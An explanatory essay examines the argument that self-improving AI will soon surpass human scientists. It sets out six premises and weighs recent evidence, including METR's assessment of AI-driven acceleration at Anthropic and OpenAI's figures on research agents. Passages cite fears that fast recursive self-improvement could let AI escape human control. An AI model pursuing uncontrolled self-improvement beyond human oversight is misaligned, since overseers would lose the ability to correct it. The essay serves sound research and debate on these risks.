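# The argument that self-improving AI will soon surpass human scientists, and what it assumes

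## The argument and the six premises it needs

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic speed-up of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which years of progress happen in months or less. The argument that one is coming goes back to the early decades of computing. It holds that building AI is intellectual work, so once AI can do that work, it can build a better AI, which can build a better one still. After enough rounds, machines far surpass human minds, including those of scientists. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next, whether or not progress accelerates. It need not involve one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can run through a whole research operation of AI systems, people, automated tests and computers, as long as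 the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

Most of the AI in this debate is language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and then train further on tasks. Training means adjusting the many numbers inside the system, a little at a time, so that its outputs score better. An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Compute is the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas, and a company with a fixed stock of chips has to split them among those uses. AI research consists largely of thinking up a change to the data, the algorithm or the training procedure, coding it, trying it at small scale and deciding whether to include it in the next large training run.

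### The argument from 1962 to 2026

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

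Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had applied the same reasoning to science. He imagined educating a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. He expected an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it, with giant strides in medicine every month. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. People would then have machines with modest intelligence and immense memory, which would still transform research, even though gifted humans would find most of the machines' work uninspired. An editor of the volume added in brackets that even a very good AI might fail to solve some problems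 for a long time, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences nobody can translate into machine language.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is his version of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. His argument says that there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The last step works by induction, with each machine designing a successor that is smarter than itself by at least a fixed margin, until one reaches AI++. This step needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains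 in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he excepted cases where disaster, scarce resources or unwillingness stopped the work.

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, focused more on speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He modelled the rate of improvement as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, explains that improvement speeds up at a crossover point, when much of the effort starts to come from the AI itself. Bostrom thought the transition to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out a slower one.

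*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because new chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it again.

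Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the AI workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as today's models do, and we can infer little from a headcount about how much 20 million similar researchers would duplicate one another's work.

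Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that work against the loop. Returns diminish, because researchers find the easy improvements first and get in each other's way. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and either could run short. Some tasks may stay hard to automate. Some processes also take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with an explosion that overcomes all four.

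It is harder to say how many researchers share this view. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff at leading companies. The interviewers invited 182 people, some of them because they had published on the subject, so the figures are a poor guide to the whole field.

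### What the argument has to assume

There is a difference between Good's version and the present one that is easy to miss. Good began with a machine that beats everyone at everything, and inferred that it would be good at designing machines. Science was in the definition from the start. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* did the same, defining superintelligence as superiority in practically every field, "including scientific creativity". The argument of 2026 runs the other way. It begins with systems that are good at AI research and has to arrive at systems that are good at everything else. What Good could stipulate now needs support, and the full argument comes to six premises:

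1. AI can do the work of AI research.
2. Gains do not become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.
3. Compute, unautomated tasks and waiting time do not hold the loop back. (An unautomated task is a step of research that AI cannot yet do and that people must still perform.)
4. Ability gained where answers are easy to check carries over to other sciences.
5. Processing data and generating hypotheses is enough for science, or any gap between that and understanding will close.
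6. Experiments and nature do not cap the pace.

Premise 1 supplies the AI workforce. Premise 2 concerns how much progress that workforce's effort produces. Chan and colleagues express this as the returns to research effort, or r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than research gets harder, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress keeps its pace, and if r is below 1, progress slows. Thorstad (2024) attacks the argument at this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, holding that its defenders have not justified the growth they assume. Premise 3 covers the remaining obstacles inside the laboratory.

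If all three are true, AI will progress quickly, but possibly only in some of the things it does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that many recent models of the loop measure efficiency, the amount of work a system does with a given amount of compute, rather than intelligence. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter. But he adds that even if efficiency went to infinity, the resulting system might not beat humans in every field, because current methods may stall where there is no clear way to score an answer.

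Chalmers had seen the same gap in 2010 and restated the argument to make it explicit. In his version, G is an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and H is an ability people care about, such as doing science. An explosion in G brings an explosion in H only if the two are linked. The link can be fairly weak, provided that a large enough rise in G always produces some rise in H, but a weak link delays the explosion in H. If each generation of systems improves G by 10%, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If H grows a hundredfold only once G has grown a thousandfold, H takes 73 generations to get there. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would turn out to be linked for an explosion to be interesting, but he called the extent of the linkage "a substantive open question". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, lists transfer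 across domains among the questions researchers still have to answer.

Premise 4 is that programming and science are linked in this way. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from a verifier, a procedure that quickly and reliably checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program test. In AI research, agents can similarly test a change and quickly observe the result. Chan and colleagues warn that advances in biology might depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Chalmers partly answers this concern by arguing that the self-improving system need not be a good scientist, as long as it gets better at building systems that are. That makes the premise easier to satisfy, but someone or something must still judge whether the new system's science is good.

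Premise 5 would be unnecessary if the argument were only about behaviour, and Chalmers tried to set it up that way. He stipulated that intelligence means the outputs a system produces, whatever goes on inside, arguing that apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world in any case. This removes the worry that a machine might do everything a scientist does and still lack a mind. But a system that processes data and proposes formulas without grasping why they hold might fail to produce some of what scientists produce, including explanations that hold up in new circumstances and new ideas about what to look for. Whether it would fail depends partly on what understanding is.

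On premise 6, Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without leaving human science far behind, since human and AI scientists would be waiting for the same results.

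### Faster, accelerating and infinite growth

Writers on the subject often conflate three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that AI progress speeds up. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year and automation triples the pace, it will double every four months. Growth is still exponential, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. This does not require any mind smarter than a human. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by computer copies of human brains, which doubles roughly every few months even though no mind in it is smarter than any existing person.

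A stronger conclusion is that progress accelerates, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. At a steady 10% a month, the ability would roughly triple in a year. If the rate rose by ten points every month, the ability would grow about 310-fold. Evidence for the weaker conclusion does not establish this one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

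The strongest conclusion is that growth would reach infinity at a finite date, which is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Chalmers quotes an early essay by Yudkowsky in which AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then, running twice as fast, double it again in one year, then in six months, then in three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Thorstad reports a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Ord shows that growth stays finite at any given date, however large the gains, if the generation time (the time one full turn of the loop takes) has any minimum, even a second. Only finitely many turns then fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount. He doubts that anyone in the field expects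 real infinity; the equations are supposed to describe part of the growth and then stop applying.

Writers also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that it meant AI progress "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", which fits the weakest of these conclusions, while Chan and colleagues require a dramatic acceleration. People who agree that an explosion is possible may therefore be agreeing to different things. AI could surpass human science without becoming infinitely capable. It could even do so without accelerating, since steady progress would get there eventually if nothing stopped it, but acceleration is what would make it happen soon.

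Acceleration alone is enough to matter for catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues fear that AI abilities could outgrow society's capacity to adapt, that people could lose control of the systems, and that whoever held the most advanced ones could escape every check on their power. When Chalmers and Yudkowsky quote Good's sentence about the last invention, they both leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

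## How much of AI research AI already does

When Good and Chalmers wrote, nobody could test the first premise, that AI can do AI research. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how their researchers use agents, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much faster its models were improving. Most of the companies' figures measure how much work agents do, which is easier to count than how much the research advances.

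### Which steps agents now take

AI research involves choosing a question, designing, coding, running and debugging an experiment, and interpreting the result. Of these steps, agents have progressed furthest in coding. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in, and it accelerated in 2026, when models started working alone for longer. Engineers now mostly direct and review the models' work.

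Agents also run and debug experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Researchers were running the most experiments per head since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved most of those problems.

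Agents often fail when nobody helps them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reported an unaided success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged code because the two companies measure different things. An engineer who gives an agent small pieces of a job and corrects it along the way will merge code the agent wrote, even if the agent could not have done the whole job alone. Kahn reports that more than half of the successes on tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed at least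 one human intervention.

Choosing research questions is still mostly human work. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's researchers hand to agents, and the company says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Researchers may simply prefer to keep that part of the job, so this alone doesn't show that agents are bad at planning. To test this more directly, METR added tasks that call for judgement to its usual tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

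Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that covered nearly the whole sequence. The experimenters took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents without the papers. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents could build the machinery for an experiment, but did badly at the rest. They did not take in feedback, and they kept going when an approach had obviously failed. The experimenters concluded that agents cannot "hill-climb" (raise a score by small steps) to a good set of hypotheses, or to a decision about what evidence would settle a question. Newer agents may already do better, but these agents failed at the same things as the ones in METR's tests.

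AI researchers had expected coding to come first. In Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 participants described a gradual path from help with programming to systems capable of scientific discovery. One thought that a model really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research. The paper divides the path into three stages: people work faster but still oversee everything, then AI handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally AI runs whole research cycles. OpenAI's figures fit the second stage, but it is harder to say how far away the third is.

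METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To determine task lengths, METR's staff time people on a large suite of computer tasks. Newsroom America reports that time horizons double every four months. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, and horizons were still growing exponentially.

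In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a stated horizon of 20 hours could be anywhere from about 9 to 46. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, because the recorded times would then understate how hard those tasks are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

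### Why more code is not proportionally more research

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human research day counts the time agents spend running, in units of eight hours, according to Popular AI (2026) in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. It doesn't show that research has tripled, because an agent that works through the night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds something.

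Anthropic calls its eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa listed reasons why the new code might be worth less than the old. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It may speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, and that may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also produce code for enjoyment that does nothing for their research. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller studies, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

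Even if every line were as good as before, faster coding would speed up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a ten-day project and an agent makes it eight times faster. The coding then takes about 0.6 days and the rest still takes five, so the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. With infinitely fast coding, it would go twice as fast. Researchers can do better by changing how they work, for example by running experiments that used to be too laborious to code. Kwa used economic models that allow for such changes and concluded that coding agents alone plausibly made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. One version gave a range of 2.33 to 2.66 times. Around the same time, Anthropic put the gain to its research and development as a whole "well short of" twofold. Both estimates can be right, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to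 wait for the same computers.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them does not reliably solve the problem. People who use AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before, so they can work much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) designed a survey that measures speed and value separately for this reason. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff that the company had cited in a February risk report, and found that it gave little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

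METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly gave some of them Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so it does not measure how either group would have done without AI, and a script's running time is among the easiest research results to measure. But because everyone had the same goal, extra code and side projects could not inflate the result.

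### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the models themselves avoids the problem of counting code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed its internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly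 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives METR's results and an earlier Anthropic estimate that Mowshowitz (2026) cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

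| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

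An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one, while 1.1 means that its pace hardly changed. METR explains the lower figure of 1.4 in two ways. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and the higher figure could be right. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 depends on models that the public cannot use. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep their most research-capable models to themselves. If they are right, outsiders will find it increasingly hard to make this kind of estimate.

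A faster pace supports premise 1 only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate the guess into a pace 1.7 times the old one due to AI alone, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Better training methods may be one of them. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. But METR's baseline period already includes the first of those models, so their arrival cannot easily explain a further speed-up after October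 2025.

The reasons for the 80% are not public. METR writes that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the matter either. For now, readers can debate the benchmark trend but have to take the share credited to AI on trust. There is some reason to trust it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without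 that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's statements had been a little more cautious than its data. Its public risk report in August described the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that it acknowledged the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

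Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on how much compute its developers train it with and how efficiently their software uses that compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from better software. For example, if the two used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra settles on software improving two to three times as fast. Better software comes from both labour and experiments, and experiments need compute too. If software progress is proportional to the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of the software acceleration, or four to nine times. Cotra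 raises this to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. METR's objections to such self-reports apply here too. The tenfold figure depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour counted for two thirds and compute for one third, the range of four to nine would fall to between roughly three and five. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with agents that fail at half of OpenAI's short tasks. Anthropic's internal models may be much better than these agents, or people may gain a lot from unreliable agents by running many at once and keeping what works. Or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

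METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this might come soon. So premise 1 is partly true. Agents do most of the coding and much of the running and debugging, while people still do most of the choosing and judging, and together they are probably faster than people alone. Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers assumes systems that can replace a human expert, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a system.

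### A faster loop and a better improver

A company can speed up its research without improving its ability to make further improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* separates the two by defining an improver, the mechanism that proposes changes to a system, tests them and decides which to keep. In each round, the improver takes the current system and some feedback and produces the next system. If the improver never changes, the systems may still get better for many rounds, as a student does under the same teacher. But recursive self-improvement, in the paper's stricter sense, requires the improver itself to improve.

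At an AI company, the improver is all the people, agents, tests and computers involved in research. When Claude writes code that is used to train the next Claude, and the next Claude then joins the research, part of the improver has changed. We cannot tell from higher benchmark scores whether it has changed for the better, since scores can also rise because an unchanged improver has had more time. To find out, we would have to give the old and new improvers the same starting point and resources, and compare what they produce. METR's pilot did this on a very small scale. It kept the task and human hours the same and changed only the model, and people with the newer model made faster progress on a piece of AI development. This is evidence that the improver got better at one narrow job over one generation. It does not show that the next generation will bring as large a gain, or that the gain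 extends to deciding what to work on.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort (which also depends on compute), and more effort produces more capable AI. He concludes from METR's findings that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because extra labour has apparently doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, but a shortage could still come later. If AI did not cause the speed-up, something else made progress easier, which would count in favour of the third link instead. Overall, he moved strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the view that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion depends on the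 strength of the whole loop with compute held fixed, and one year of faster progress is weak evidence of that.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. If it is the model, nothing reported so far is self-improvement in the full sense, because people decide what to train and whether to use the result. If it is the company, it was improving itself long before AI wrote any of its code. According to a technical paper he quotes, every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Code has such a signal because tests pass or fail, but there is nothing comparable for choosing a research question. Salvaggio also worries that a closed loop would have too little variety. The agents are copies of the same trained model, so left alone they may converge on the same ideas and amplify them.

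The argument for an intelligence explosion is compatible with the broad answer, since a loop that includes people can still add to its own capacity. Current loops also aren't closed in the way Salvaggio fears, because researchers bring in new questions and every experiment adds new data. But his objection does apply to the fully automated version, in which millions of agents replace a few thousand people. If those people were supplying the variety and judgement, adding more agents might not make up for their absence.

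### What "twice as fast" measures

The most quoted finding is that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. Ord uses chess to explain why the meaning of such a claim depends on the scale. Measured by Elo rating, chess programs have improved roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, so it is equally correct to call its improvement exponential. Ord argues that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and that there is little agreement about which scale is the natural one, or whether one exists.

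The AECI is a scale of this kind. If ten points on such an index correspond to a doubling of some underlying strength, and the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 19, progress on the index is 1.9 times as fast, but the yearly gain in strength has gone from a doubling to nearly a quadrupling. Stretching the scale can also create or remove acceleration. If points near the top of an index are easier to gain than points lower down, steady research will look as if it is speeding up. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (its models already get most of the answers right), so the top of the scale depends on fewer and fewer informative questions.

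A sudden doubling of the pace would still be a doubling on any smooth scale, because stretching a scale changes the slopes just before and just after a given moment by the same factor. A gradual acceleration, however, could disappear on a different scale. METR compared the average slope over nineteen months with the average over about twelve months, and averages over periods that long could reflect either kind of change. So the estimate is better evidence that something changed around late 2025 than that the pace doubled.

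Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, so the two measures agree about whether there is a singularity. Two measures can disagree when one of them has a ceiling. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, the average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system ever stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, while its reliability has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations contained an infinity that turned out to be an artefact of the coordinates.

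METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. In Ord's view, an infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of tasks in the test suite with perfect reliability, however long they were. That system might still learn from examples far less efficiently than a person, or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. An infinite horizon would not make the self-improvement loop infinitely fast, because the horizon measures how long a task a system can handle, not how fast it works.

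METR's results in November are a mild case of what Ord describes. Models' time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, but models had yet to design a new evaluation that METR's staff could use. METR restricts its finding about Anthropic to "well-specified tasks" and says that the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. An index that gave more weight to choosing questions and judging results could show a smaller speed-up over the same year, or a larger one if those abilities rose quickly from a low start. Nobody has published such an index, though it would be the relevant one for AI research as a whole.

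## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If AI could do all the work of AI research, progress would jump to a faster pace, because companies would have far more researchers. Whether progress then kept accelerating depends on premise 2. Each improvement adds to the AI workforce, but it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain may be harder to find. Philosophers have argued about which effect is stronger, and economists have tried to measure it.

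### Proportionality and recalcitrance

Chalmers's version of the premise is the proportionality thesis, that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. Without it, self-improvement can continue forever with little total gain. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, that one manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine. Chalmers thought this unlikely. He noted that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person has designed nothing of importance.

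In Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance, the outcome also depends on how recalcitrance changes. Once AI supplies nearly all the effort, effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out, so intelligence grows by the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of its current level. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

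Bostrom expected AI to be easy to improve around the human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb whole libraries. Developers have already captured much of that gain by training language models on huge amounts of internet text. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of such text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028.

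### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find. The best evidence for this comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared research effort with results in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The economists found the same pattern in agriculture and medicine.

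This is still compatible with an explosion. Over the four decades Bloom's team studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That is about five doublings of output per doubling of effort, or an r of about 5. If chips had supplied their own researchers in proportion to their density, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply an r of only about a third. Ideas get harder to find almost everywhere, but how much harder varies widely. The figure for chips is also too high for our purpose. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team counted all research spending, including equipment, whereas only the labour grows in a software loop.

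Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from early growth rates. Bacteria in a dish double steadily until they run out of food, and we can't tell the size of the dish from the first few hours of growth. Ord agrees that explosive growth would probably be the first part of an S-shaped curve. But he argues that if the curve flattens only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a model of the explosive part could still describe most of the rise.

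Estimates of the distance to the ceiling are mostly guesswork. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that once AI research is fully automated, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. They start by estimating that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first system that can automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. The rest of the range comes from guesses about how far the brain is from ideal. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives studying their own field, and they don't live long enough to learn as much as their brains could hold.

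Nobody has observed a gain close to a millionfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. A forecast that relies on a millionfold gain therefore assumes that returns hold up far beyond the measured range, so Thorstad's warning has some force.

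Finally, he objects that being intelligent is different from being able to design intelligence. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person shows that a gifted designer can make something valuable, but not that a designer who is 10% more intelligent makes a machine that is 10% more intelligent. The first computers were not intelligent at all. Defenders can drop general intelligence from the argument and reply that the loop only requires AI that gets better at AI research, which we can study by comparing research effort with the resulting progress. But this reply only supports an explosion in one ability, which Chalmers called G, so the argument still depends on premise 4 for every other ability.

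### Is science already self-improving?

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries. Yet he saw only steady progress, even though the resources going into science grew exponentially. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He suggested that this is because the founders of a field solve its easiest problems, researchers in a large field find it harder to keep up with one another, and newcomers need longer and longer training. He expected self-improving AI to face similar obstacles.

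Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. His general answer, which he had also given in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is that science has improved nearly everything except scientists' brains. If progress has been steady when only the tools improved, it should be faster when the brains improve too.

Yudkowsky's point also holds for the number of researchers. Better physics doesn't create more physicists, except indirectly, when governments decide to pay for them. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to their progress, economists' standard model predicts steady progress whether r is 5 or 0.5. So we can infer little from the steady progress of science about how a system that supplies its own researchers would progress.

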